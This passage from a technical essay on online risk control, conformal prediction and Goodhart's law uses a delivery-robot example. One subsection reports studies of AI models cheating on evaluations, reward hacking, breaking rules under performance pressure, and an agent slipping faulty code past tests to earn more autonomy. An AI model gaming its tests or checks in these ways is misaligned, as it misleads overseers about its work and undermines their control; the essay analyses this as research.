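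The guarantee allows a retreat to the safe policy, and the method uses that policy whenever the data do not support a larger cap. In the example, the permitted robot still refuses 62.5% of requests. The safe policy must also give some probability to every action that the new policy might take. If it always refused, the cap on driving would be β × 0 = 0, and the robot could never start driving.

Limited caution sometimes improved results in experiments. In a simulated search for useful sequences, such as protein sequences, over 80% of proposals soon broke the constraint when there was no control. Targets above 0.6 gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the search wasted fewer trials on proposals that could not work.

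Even when the expected loss is within the target, some selected policies can exceed the target by a wide margin. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to limit the chance, in each round, of selecting a policy whose risk is above the target to at most δ.

A learner picks the policy that looks best, which may be one whose risk has been underestimated. If 20 candidates each have an independent 10% chance of looking safer than they are by some margin, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the likely size of the largest underestimate among all candidates. They add this amount to every candidate's estimated risk and keep only those that still meet the target. If none does, the system uses a fallback policy known to be safe.

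The method assumes a finite list of candidates, contexts drawn independently from one distribution, and policies that give every action some minimum probability. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so the chance of exceeding the target may be above δ early on but approaches δ or less as data accumulate. As with conformal policy control, the assumption about contexts fails when requests change in response to the robot.

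In tests on cancer diagnosis, stock investment and safety questions, the method had the lowest risk of the methods compared. The safety-question test used a sequence of language models fixed in advance, so the answers did not affect which model came next. Like conformal policy control, the method sets no lower limit on risk or usefulness. A system that used the fallback in every round would satisfy the guarantee, and the extra margin makes the fallback more likely when data are scarce.

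## Goodhart effects: when a loss target stops measuring safety

The delivery robot that empties the square has a low incident rate because the customers it endangered are gone, so the rate no longer shows how safely it drives. This is an example of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down when somebody relies on them to control a system. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

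### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call what the operator wants the *goal* and the number she uses in its place the *proxy*. In a Goodhart effect, optimisation breaks the statistical link between the two. The paper distinguishes four ways this happens. Most of the degenerate behaviours resemble one of these mechanisms, but several fit badly.

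*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy is the goal plus a random error, the best-scoring cases tend to have had lucky errors, so they are worse than they look. Suppose a designer tests ten versions of the robot on 500 requests each, and every version has a true incident rate of 6%. Each version has about a 20% chance of meeting the 5% target by causing 25 incidents or fewer, so the chance that at least one passes is about 89%. A designer who keeps trying versions until one passes is relying on luck, which none of the degenerate behaviours needs. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect cannot be avoided with an inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four to beat, using Bayesian statistics. Both can be right, because the designer can estimate how much luck contributed and discount the winner's score, but the winner will still be worse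 than it looked.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between a measure and its goal no longer holds. Among robots that make similar numbers of deliveries, a lower incident rate means better driving, but the robot with the lowest rate is the one that never leaves its parking space. Always taking the cautious option is therefore a case of extremal Goodhart, though an imperfect one, because the incident rate still measures safety correctly. The parked robot is safe but not useful, and the incident rate never measured usefulness.

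*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone's intervention changes the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the examples of a teacher who alters test scores and of windmills that change the wind speeds their builder relied on. The schedule of full and empty sets resembles the altered scores, since it fixes the number of misses directly, and steering resembles the windmills. The customers who left the reckless robot also lowered its incident rate, but nobody was trying to lower it, so that case falls outside the definition, which requires optimisation.

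*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Padding works the same way, because the robot's extra laps exist only to be counted. Declining hard cases is also adversarial if whoever picks the cases gains from a good score, as surgeons did under report cards. But a robot that follows a fixed refusal rule can produce the same record with nothing to gain from it.

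### Constraints and search

Goodhart's law is about optimisation, whereas a loss bound is a constraint. An incident rate of 4.9% satisfies a 5% target as well as a rate of 0% does, so the target gives no reason to push the rate lower. Gaming a constraint requires a search that compares behaviours and chooses among them, and the constraint must *bind*, meaning it rules out what the search would otherwise choose. For example, a robot whose preferred way of driving already meets the target has no reason to drive extra laps to lower its incident rate.

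The conformal controller adjusts one number, λ, by a fixed rule based on one loss, and it doesn't search. Extra laps raise λ, but the controller never compares days with and without them, and it can't order any. It can still produce degenerate behaviour, for example when the step is very large or after customers have left. These failures come from the settings and the data, and better predictions or more computing power would not make the controller more likely to search for them.

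Lekeufack and colleagues end their paper with a proposal that adds a search. One model predicts the utility of each possible decision and another predicts its loss. In each round, the system picks

the decision with the highest predicted utility among those with a predicted loss of at most λₜ,

and the controller then updates λₜ from the actual loss. If λₜ falls to λsafe or below, the system must revert to a safe decision. This is the version for which they offer no guarantee on utility.

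The search tends to find the decisions whose loss the model underestimates. Suppose the robot can choose among 100 fast paths through the square, each with a true incident rate of 30%. The loss model is right about 97 of them but predicts 4% for the other three, so its average error is less than one percentage point. Slow driving has an incident rate of 10%, which the model also predicts correctly. When λ is between 0.04 and 0.10, the planner always picks one of the three underestimated paths, because the correct predictions rule out every other option.

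The loss bound still holds because the controller uses actual incidents. With a small step, λ hovers around 0.04, and the robot alternates between driving fast through the square and refusing to go there, never driving slowly. The average incident rate reaches 5% when the robot accepts 70% of the requests through the square, and 30% of its trips there end in an incident. With accurate predictions, λ would hover around 0.30 and the robot would alternate between fast and slow driving. The overall incident rate would be the same, but the rate in the square would fall to 21%, and the average output would be 0.964 instead of 0.94.

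Researchers who optimise under learned constraints know this problem. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) calls a learned constraint optimistic wherever it is more lenient than the true one, and notes that the optimiser can accept decisions there that are impossible in reality. According to *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025), solutions found with learned constraints frequently violate the true ones.

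Training a policy under a cost limit searches more widely because it compares whole courses of behaviour. Doing nothing is one way to meet the limit, and steering is another. Suppose the reward is useful output and the limit is an average incident rate of 5%. Over 10,000 requests, the best policy without steering drives fast on the quiet streets and on 55% of trips through the square, and slowly on the rest, for a total output of 9,640. If the robot instead empties the square, and requests from quiet streets replace the lost ones, it makes 9,800 deliveries and stays within the limit. Training would select this policy if the search found it. If no new requests replaced the lost ones, the robot would make only 8,000 deliveries, and training would reject the policy.

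### When optimising a proxy starts to do harm

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues study when training on an imperfect reward begins to reduce the true reward. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function is a direction in the space of frequencies, and training moves the policy as far as possible in that direction. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, called a polytope. The angle between two reward functions, measured within the space the polytope occupies, measures how much they differ. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies alike.

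A fenced field illustrates this in two dimensions. Suppose the true reward is the distance walked east, and the proxy is the distance walked in a direction 60° north of east. A learner starts in the middle of the field and walks in the proxy's direction, gaining half a metre of true reward per metre. It then reaches a fence that runs 30° west of north. It can still gain half a metre on the proxy per metre by following the fence, but it loses half a metre of true reward. In open ground, following any proxy less than 90° from the true reward increases the true reward. The harm begins at a boundary, and it becomes more likely with more training because each new boundary turns the learner further from the proxy's direction.

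Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids with an exit to find. They generated rewards at random and varied how strongly the learner optimised the proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in real systems.

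They also derive a rule for stopping in time. If the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance, with the proxy scaled to length 1, falls below sin θ. In the field, θ is 60°, so the threshold is about 0.87. The gain is 1 in the open and 0.5 along the fence, so the learner stops at the fence. The rule works because a step at an angle φ to the proxy gains cos φ per unit of distance, which is at least sin θ only when φ + θ is at most 90°, and such a step cannot reduce any reward within θ of the proxy.

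The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment. It also stopped too early in many, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. If the designer underestimates θ, the rule may not prevent the fall.

A cost limit adds another boundary to this picture, because a policy's cost is a weighted sum of the same frequencies. If training never reaches the limit, it has no effect. Once training reaches it, the learner moves along it towards higher-reward policies that the limit still allows.

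Goodhart effects also depend on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the proxy as the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the effect is weak. If very large errors are much more common than that, and more common than very large values of the goal, then among the highest scores, higher scores go with worse results. Very large errors are rare in an average of many independent losses between 0 and 1, but they may not be rare in a model's predictions of utility, which is another reason for caution about a planner that maximises those predictions.

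### Models that exploit their scoring

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set aside adversarial Goodhart because the language models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their scores, but it warned that later models might be able to. Tests from 2026 show that some models now manipulate their scores.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depends on how METR treats these attempts:

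| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| no data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It also warns that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Likewise, a falling incident rate could mean that a learner is causing fewer incidents or that fewer of them are being detected.

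In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models 20 programming tasks, three times each, in an environment with the answers removed. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out. On two tasks, no model did this, and those tasks were among the easiest, judging by how little the scores varied between runs. More models tended to do it on harder tasks. This fits the argument about constraints, since passing the tests is an obstacle only when honest work isn't enough. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, made no attempts that Gui counts as cheating. The study included no GPT models, and separating cheating from ordinary searching takes some judgement.

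Rates of reward hacking vary widely. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares R1-Zero's rate with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model that had less reinforcement learning. The comparison suggests that a stronger search for reward increases exploitation, though it covers only one family of models. The survey advises against combining rates from different tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 games, likewise found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

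Models also break rules under pressure to meet a performance target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for this in 40 scenarios. The models often judged their own actions unethical afterwards.

Exploits like these can make a conformal controller loosen limits it should tighten. Suppose λ sets how much a programming agent may do without human review, a job counts as a loss if it fails its tests, and the target loss rate is 5%. If 8% of jobs are faulty but the agent gets half of the faulty ones past the tests, the measured loss is 4%. The controller then raises λ, which gives the agent more freedom, while the bound on the measured loss still holds.

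### Would a better loss function solve the problem?

One objection is that the operator simply chose a bad loss function. She cares about deliveries and delays but counts only incidents. A 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which Karwowski and colleagues cite, supports this diagnosis. Under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that omits some of what matters can have arbitrarily bad results. So suppose she adds charges of 0.5 for each refusal and 0.05 for each slow delivery, and keeps the target at 5%:

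| Policy | Loss counting incidents only | Loss with charges for refusal and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0% | 50% |
| Refuse every request through the square | 0.8% | 10.8% |
| Fast on quiet streets, slow in the square | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Fast everywhere | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Fast everywhere, with 5,385 extra laps | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empty the square with 200 incidents, then fast everywhere | 3.0% | 3.0% |

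The objection is right to the extent that the new loss deals with inactivity. Refusing every request, or every request through the square, now misses the target by a wide margin, while the sensible policy still meets it.

After this change, the theorem behind the loss bound no longer applies, since the robot's safe setting was refusing, which is now charged at ten times the target. Different charges can't avoid this problem, because if some setting meets the target on every possible sequence, a system that stays at that setting forever also meets it. The operator can have both the bound and a useful robot only if the safe setting is itself useful, such as handing each parcel to a human courier at a charge of 0.04.

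Padding still passes just as easily, because the extra laps involve no refusals or delays. The operator could add a penalty for driving without a parcel, but the robot's owner could then sign up a newspaper that wants 5,385 copies delivered along quiet streets. These deliveries are genuine, so no single round warrants a penalty. The average loss falls by the same amount as it did with the extra laps, and the square stays just as dangerous.

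Steering does better under the new loss than under the old one. Under the old loss, the sensible policy did slightly better than the robot that empties the square. Under the new one it does worse, because its 2,000 slow deliveries add to its loss. The other robot incurs no loss for customers who no longer order, because a loss function that scores one round at a time doesn't count requests that never arrive.

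Prediction sets have a similar problem when the operator checks their length as well as their coverage. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two doctors who estimate recovery times. 60% of patients recover within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells a random three quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and tells the rest that they will recover at once. Both are right for 60% of patients, but Bob scores better because his intervals average 3.75 years and Alice's average 4. Min and colleagues propose also measuring how much the interval for the same patient changes when the method runs again. This would expose Bob, but not a doctor who told every fourth patient on a fixed list that they would recover at once.

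Karwowski and colleagues also cite Skalse, Howe and others, who proved in 2022 that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be safe from this kind of exploitation in every environment and for every true reward. The theorem concerns proxies that a learner maximises, so it applies to the reward of a trained policy but not to the conformal controller, which maximises nothing.

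## Efficiency: what the guarantee costs in useful output

A loss that charges for refusals leaves the robot without a safe setting, so the loss bound no longer applies. The operator can instead leave the loss as it was and report a second number beside it, which measures how useful the output is. This is the system's *efficiency*. For prediction sets, it is usually the average size,

average size = (size of set 1 + … + size of set T)/T,

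where the size of an interval is its length and the size of a set of labels is the number of labels in it. For decisions, it is the useful output, as in the delivery robot's scores for fast trips, slow trips and refusals.

Whether a smaller set is more useful depends on what people do with it. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* gives the example of a search system that returns a shortlist of documents. Each extra document means more work for the reader, and returning the whole collection would make the search pointless. Similarly, a factory that gets a list of possible faults in a part has to prepare tools for each one. But the trading agent acts only when its interval excludes zero, so it gains nothing if the interval shrinks from [−1%, 3%] to [−1%, 2%].

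A single infinite interval makes the average length infinite. The median stays finite as long as fewer than half of the intervals are infinite, so it can hide them. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, assume a known upper limit on the forecast error, so that the full set has a finite length. They mention using twice the largest error in past data as the limit in practice. A method that covers 94% of outcomes will tend to have smaller sets than one that covers 96%, so Liu and colleagues compare size and coverage together over a wide range of targets.

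Even a correct average is hard to interpret alone because, as Srinivas points out, a large set may mean that the outcome is hard to predict or that the method is wasteful. She compares the average with the length of the shortest fixed interval, chosen with hindsight, that would have covered at least a share 1 − α of the outcomes. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and 90% of them fall within an interval of length 0.1. The best fixed interval then has length 0.1, while the schedule of full and empty sets has an average length of 0.9.

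### Data in random order

In Srinivas's setting, a method knows the number of days T in advance. Each day it outputs an interval between 0 and 1 and then sees the outcome. Her algorithm keeps the same interval until its miss rate on all past outcomes exceeds an allowed rate. It then finds the shortest interval with an acceptable miss rate on those outcomes, stretches it about its centre by a factor μ, and uses the result until it fails the same test. A minimum length, called *minwidth*, stops the intervals from becoming arbitrarily short.

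If the data are exchangeable, the algorithm can use μ = 1 (no stretching) and an allowed rate slightly above α that approaches α over time. The expected length of its longest interval is at most that of the best fixed interval (or minwidth, if that is larger) plus 1/T². Its expected coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most a constant times √(log T/T), and √(log T/T) is about 0.03 when T is 10,000 days. This works because past and future outcomes come from the same pool in random order, so with enough data, every interval's coverage so far is close to its coverage on the remaining days.

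The guarantee applies to the average over the run, and coverage on a particular day can be worse. Suppose that 80% of the outcomes are 0.5, 10% are 0 and 10% are 1, in random order. The shortest intervals that cover 90% run from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. By the last day, the algorithm has seen every outcome but one. If the remaining outcome is a 0, the algorithm has seen more ones than zeros, so it picks the interval from 0.5 to 1, which has the better record, and misses. If the remaining outcome is a 1, it picks the other interval and also misses. Coverage on the last day is therefore 80% instead of 90%. Srinivas's proof shows that there cannot be many such days.

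### Why arbitrary sequences cost more

On arbitrary sequences, no method can match the best fixed interval. For example, a 10% target over 10,000 days allows 1,000 misses. Outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.001 for the first 1,000 days. They range up to 0.01 in the next 1,000-day block, then up to 0.1, then up to 1. The growth stops after one of these blocks, but nobody knows in advance which one, and all later outcomes lie below 0.0001.

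With hindsight, the best fixed interval leaves out the last block before the drop, which has exactly 1,000 outcomes, and covers everything else, so its length is a tenth of that block's range. A method that covers half of a block's outcomes needs sets that average at least half the block's range, which is five times the best length if the growth stops there. A method that always stays below five times the best length must therefore miss more than half of the outcomes in every block. If all four blocks arrive, it has over 2,000 misses, twice the permitted number. So a method that keeps its misses near 1,000 must sometimes use an interval at least five times the best length. If each block's range were a thousand times the previous one, the same argument would give a factor of 500.

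Srinivas proves the general version. If a method's longest set is always at most μ times as long as the best fixed interval (or minwidth), then on some sequence its misses exceed αT by a factor of about

log(1/minwidth)/log μ,

up to a constant, and up to the point where it misses a constant share of all rounds. With minwidth = 0.001 and μ = 5, the factor is 6.9/1.6, or about 4.3. Random choices do not help, and neither do sets that consist of several pieces. If the limit of μ applies only to the average length, log(1/α) is added to the denominator. With α = 0.1, the factor falls to about 1.8, because a method can then afford a few very long sets.

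Her algorithm achieves the factor of log(1/minwidth)/log μ, again up to a constant, for any μ above 3. It keeps an interval until the interval has missed more than αT past outcomes, the number allowed for the whole run. The proof shows that each replacement has to be much longer than the last:

- Two intervals that have each missed at most 1,000 outcomes must overlap after 2,001 days, because there is at least one outcome that both of them cover.
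- With μ = 5, the interval in use extends beyond the short interval it was built from by twice the short one's length on each side.
- The next short interval must overlap the previous one and also reach beyond the stretched one, so it is at least twice as long as the previous one.

It takes about ten doublings to get from 0.001 to 1, so there can be only about ten replacements. Each interval misses at most 1,001 times while it is in use.

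The constant matters, however. Counting the first 2,001 days as misses and adding 1,001 for each of about 11 intervals gives roughly 13,000 misses, more than the number of days. At a 10% target, the proof therefore gives no coverage guarantee with these settings. At a 1% target, it limits misses to about 13%. The theorem is more useful as evidence that length and misses trade off against each other than as a practical guarantee.

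### No method is best for both kinds of data

An operator rarely knows whether her data are exchangeable, so she would like one algorithm that does as well as possible in both cases. Srinivas proves that none exists. If a method's longest set is always at most μ times the best length on arbitrary sequences, then even on some sequence of independent draws from one distribution it must exceed αT misses by a factor of about

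the smaller of log(1/α) and log(1/minwidth)/log μ,

again up to a constant. With α = 0.1 and the earlier values, these are 2.3 and 4.3, so the factor is about 2.3.

The extra misses come from hedging against a change in the data. On day 2,000, a short interval that has missed 1,000 outcomes could still be the best one if outcomes shrink and it covers everything from then on. A method that drops it too soon risks using intervals that are far too long. Srinivas's algorithm therefore allows a miss rate of αT/t on day t, which is 50% on day 2,000, 20% on day 5,000, and 10% only on the last day. These rates add up to about 3,300 misses over the run, apart from sampling error. On exchangeable data, the other version of the algorithm would miss only slightly more than 1,000 outcomes, but it lacks this protection if the data change.

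### Limits on the sequence that happens

The same difficulty arises for decisions. In 2009, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu studied learning with *sample-path constraints*. These constraints, which include loss targets, limit the average penalty over the sequence that actually happens. They showed that a learner cannot, in general, match the reward of the best fixed policy that would have met the limit.

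Suppose the delivery robot can only drive fast or refuse, and is allowed at most 500 incidents in 10,000 requests. In the first 5,000 requests, 10% of trips end in an incident. Then the roads become safer, and the rate falls to either zero or 5%. If it falls to zero, the best fixed policy accepts every request, which causes 500 incidents and gives 10,000 deliveries. If it falls to 5%, the best fixed policy accepts two thirds of requests at random, which also causes 500 incidents but gives only 6,667 deliveries.

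To match the first policy, the robot has to accept all of the first 5,000 requests, which uses up its allowed incidents. If the rate then falls to 5%, it must refuse every later request and finishes with 5,000 deliveries. If it accepts fewer early requests, it falls short of the first policy when the rate drops to zero. The best compromise is to accept about 4,167 of the first 5,000, which leaves the robot 833 deliveries short in either case. The shortfall would be ten times as large in a run ten times as long, so more data would not remove it.

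A learner without the limit can get close to the best fixed option on any sequence, as the next section explains. Under the limit, each incident uses up part of an allowance that might be more useful later, and the learner has to decide whether to save that allowance before it knows what comes next.

### Validity and length as a game

Real data are usually neither perfectly exchangeable nor adversarial. Principato and Stoltz look for a method that guarantees coverage on every sequence and gives shorter intervals when the data are better behaved.

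They describe the problem as a repeated game. The system has a fixed set of past scores, say nine, which divide the possible scores into ten ranges. In each round, the learner picks a miss level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Level 0 gives the full set, level 0.1 gives an interval that reaches the largest past score, level 0.2 gives one that reaches the second largest, and so on until level 1, which gives the empty set. The opponent picks which of the ten ranges the new score falls into. The learner receives 1 for a miss or 0 for a hit, along with the length of its interval.

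Blackwell's theory of *approachability* (1956) is about whether a learner, in a game whose payoffs have several parts, can force the average payoff into a target region whatever the opponent does. Here the target region is a miss rate of at most α and an average length below some limit. If that limit is the length of the full set, the learner can always succeed by mixing full and empty sets. The question is when it can meet a lower limit without knowing in advance how the opponent plays.

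Principato and Stoltz use a method called opportunistic approachability. In each round, a calibrated forecaster gives a probability for each of the ten ranges, and the learner picks the highest miss level at which the forecast chance of a miss is at most α. If α is 0.25 and the forecast gives every range a probability of 10%, the learner picks level 0.2, which has a 20% chance of a miss. If scores grow and the two highest ranges have 20% each, level 0.2 would have a 40% chance of a miss, so the learner picks level 0.1 instead.

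The forecaster can be one of the randomised forecasters that pass calibration tests without any knowledge. Its forecasts are still useful here because the learner needs only the right frequencies, and calibration ensures that those are right on average whatever the opponent does. The miss rate therefore ends up at or below α on every sequence. The length depends on the data:

| Data | Average length in the long run |
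|---|---|
| Exchangeable | that of the standard conformal interval |
| Nearly exchangeable | at most one step longer, meaning an interval that reaches the next larger past score |
| One shift to a new stable distribution | that of the shortest available interval that keeps the miss rate within α on the new data |
| Chosen by an adversary | no guarantee below the full set |

The first and third rows need a technical condition that excludes borderline values of α. In the first row, for example, α must not be one of the levels on the grid.

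The last row shows why this result is compatible with Srinivas's impossibility theorem, which covers methods that guarantee reasonably short intervals on every sequence. This method has no length guarantee against an adversary. According to Principato and Stoltz, no earlier method with coverage on every sequence was known to reach the standard length on exchangeable data. They cite a 2022 analysis by Zaffran and colleagues in which adaptive conformal inference gave longer intervals than the standard method on such data. The excess length was proportional to the step size of adaptive conformal inference, though the proof made a simplifying assumption.

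The guarantee applies to the long run and gives no figure for a run of 1,000 rounds. The past scores stay fixed, so all intervals at a given level have the same length, whether the input is easy or hard.

### Tight long-run coverage makes single rounds worse

A stricter coverage target also reduces useful output, even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. An earlier section gave the two extreme cases of the result by Gui and colleagues. The full version uses an exponent β between 0 and 1. On every sequence, the miss rate must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of its target α, so the number of misses must stay within a constant times T^(1−β) of αT. A larger β means a stricter limit.

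They compare a method with the ideal forecaster, called the *oracle*. The two disagree in a round if the outcome lies in one's set but not the other's. Over T rounds, the smallest number of disagreements that any method can guarantee grows like T^max(1/2, β). The √T part comes from learning the distribution from data, and the T^β part comes from the limit.

The T^β part comes from the full and empty sets that a method must output whenever its number of misses reaches a limit. A total that wanders at random between two limits spends a share of its time at them that is roughly inversely proportional to the distance between them. If that distance is of order T^(1−β), the number of forced sets is of order T/T^(1−β), which is T^β. This applies when β is at least one half, because smaller values of β give looser limits, which an ideal forecaster hardly ever reaches.

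The table shows these rates for T = 10,000 and α = 0.1, where an ideal forecaster's number of misses has a standard deviation of 30. The permitted gap assumes a constant of 2. The other columns give only the growth rate, without its constant:

| β | Permitted gap between misses and αT | Disagreements, best rate | Disagreements, adaptive conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,262 | 100 | 398 |
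| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 631 | 2,512 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3,981 | 6,310 |

Tightening the limit from β = 0.3 to β = 0.5 does not worsen the results in the third column. After that, each step towards the target worsens the coverage of single rounds. The standard conformal method achieves the best rate when combined with the substitution rule described earlier.

The last column is for the version that moves its threshold directly, with steps that shrink like t^(−(1−β)). This version does worse at every β between 0 and 1 because its threshold keeps fluctuating around the right value by an amount of order √(step size), and over T rounds these fluctuations add up to T^((1+β)/2). In Gui and colleagues' simulations, with 500 runs of 250,000 rounds each, adaptive conformal inference accumulated disagreements faster than the other method at all three values of β they tried.

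Replacing a slightly smaller set with the full set counts as much toward disagreement as replacing a tiny one, so disagreement does not measure size. Gui and colleagues leave the effect on size as an open question.

### Never exceeding the quota

*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* measures a similar increase in set size. It requires the number of misses after t rounds to be at most αt, for every t and every sequence. A factory might need such a rule if each missed fault calls for an immediate repair and the repair budget, which can't be spent in advance, grows by enough for one repair before every tenth part.

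With α = 0.1, the first nine sets must be full, because even one miss would exceed the limit of 0.9 misses over nine rounds. In one of the paper's examples, outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the best interval with a 10% chance of a miss has length 0.8775. The total length of nine full sets is about 1.1 more than that of nine such intervals.

The rule's *excess size* is its expected total size minus T times the size of the best set at the target miss rate. The calculation assumes independent draws from one distribution, which the method may be given in full, so the excess does not come from having to learn. It has two main sources. Each permitted miss that the method does not use adds size, 1.2 in the example. Varying the chance of a miss from round to round also adds size, because raising it in one round saves less than lowering it by the same amount in another adds. In the example, a round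 with a miss probability of q instead of α adds (q − α)²/4. For the nine full sets, the two parts are 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and 9 × 0.01/4 = 0.0225, for the same total of 1.1.

How fast the price grows depends on when somebody measures it:

| When the size is measured | Growth of the extra size | For T = 1,000,000, without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| At a final round known in advance | log T | 14 |
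| At whichever fixed round has the highest expected cost | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| At the worst moment of each run, picked afterwards | √T | 1,000 |

If the final round is known, the method can plan to use its whole quota of misses by then. In each round it counts the ways to finish the run within the quota, and sets its chance of a miss to the share of those that begin with a miss. It then behaves like an ideal forecaster that stays within the quota by luck. The probability of this falls only like a power of T, and the extra size is at most proportional to the logarithm of one over that probability.

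If the running loss must meet the target at every round, the method has to hold some of its allowed misses in reserve. Holding back L misses reduces useful output by an amount proportional to L. A smaller reserve runs low more often, and the resulting corrections reduce output by about T/L² in total over T rounds. The two reductions are about equal when L is T^(1/3).

Someone who picks the worst moment in hindsight also sees the effects of chance. The method has to compensate for bad luck with larger sets, and chance fluctuations accumulated over T rounds are of order √T.

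These amounts are small next to the total size, which is 877,500 for a million rounds in the example. In a simulation with 16,380 rounds, the paper's method for an unknown final round had an extra size of about 18.9, or 0.13% of the total, almost all of it from unused misses. The smallest possible extra size was about 5.7, so the method was not close to optimal despite its good growth rate.

The loss of efficiency was greater on real data. In the paper's tests on California house prices with two forecasting models, adaptive conformal inference without a guard exceeded the quota in every run, by up to 12 misses. Adding a guard that outputs the full set whenever another miss would exceed the quota removed all the violations and made the average interval 2.9% longer for one model and 4.1% longer for the other.

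This is consistent with Gui and colleagues' result that holding the gap to order 1/T forces disagreements on a constant share of rounds, because their main theorem limits misses from above and below, while the quota limits them only from above. When they allow the two limits to differ, the looser one determines the rate. An operator who worries only about too many misses can therefore enforce a strict upper limit with little loss of useful output if she tolerates a somewhat lower miss rate than planned.

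### What an efficiency figure catches

Full sets, blind schedules and blanket refusal are easy to spot in an efficiency report, because either the average set size is at or near its maximum or the useful output is zero.

Padding and steering are harder to detect. In the table, the careful policy drives fast on quiet streets and slowly in the square. The other policies are the degenerate ones from earlier sections.

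| Policy | Rounds | Incident rate | Total useful output | Output per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 10,000 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse 95% of requests, drive blind on 5% | 10,000 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse every request through the square | 10,000 | 0.8% | 8,000 | 0.80 |
| Careful policy | 10,000 | 2.8% | 9,200 | 0.92 |
| Fast everywhere, with 5,385 empty laps | 15,385 | 4.8% | 10,000 | 0.65 |
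| Fast everywhere, with 5,385 newspaper deliveries | 15,385 | 4.8% | 15,385 | 1.00 |
| Empty the square, new quiet requests replace the lost ones | 10,000 | 3.0% | 9,800 | 0.98 |
| Empty the square, nothing replaces the lost requests | 8,200 | 3.4% | 8,000 | 0.98 |

All eight policies meet the 5% target. The robot that refuses every request through the square produces 13% less than the careful policy, so the report would show a problem, although an operator might attribute it to a slow month.

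The empty laps produce more total output than the careful policy, because the robot drives fast everywhere, but much less output per round. Steering without replacement requests produces less total output but more per round. Reporting both figures would therefore raise a question about each of these policies. But the newspaper deliveries and steering with replacement requests beat the careful policy on both. In these figures, a fast trip through the square counts as 1 and a slow one as 0.6. The 30% incident rate affects only the average loss, where the easy rounds offset it.

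Prediction sets have the same problem. Suppose that outcomes lie between 0 and 0.01 on nine days out of ten and are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the tenth. A forecaster who knows which kind of day is coming, and covers 90% of outcomes on each kind, gives intervals with an average length of 0.098. A forecaster who always says "between 0 and 0.01" gives intervals of length 0.01 and covers just over 90% of outcomes overall. Srinivas notes that the best interval in hindsight may work like this, with lower coverage on days when outcomes are spread out. The second forecaster does better on coverage and size together, with intervals almost ten times shorter, but misses 99% of outcomes on the days when they are spread out.

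## Regret: comparing the learner with what it could have done

An average set size is hard to judge without knowing how small the sets could have been. *Regret* provides the comparison. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best alternative in a stated comparison class, picked with hindsight. If every alternative in the class stays the same for the whole run, the result is *external regret*. For a method that uses threshold sₜ in round t,

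external regret = total of ℓₜ(sₜ) over all rounds − total of ℓₜ(b) over all rounds,

where ℓₜ(s) is the loss that threshold s has in round t, and b is the fixed threshold with the lowest total. A learner has *no regret* if this number grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round shrinks to zero.

A count of misses would not work as the loss, because the full set never misses and would always be the best alternative. Online conformal methods use the pinball loss described in the first section. For a score S and a threshold s, it can be written as

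pinball loss = α × s + (amount by which S exceeds s, if it does) − α × S.

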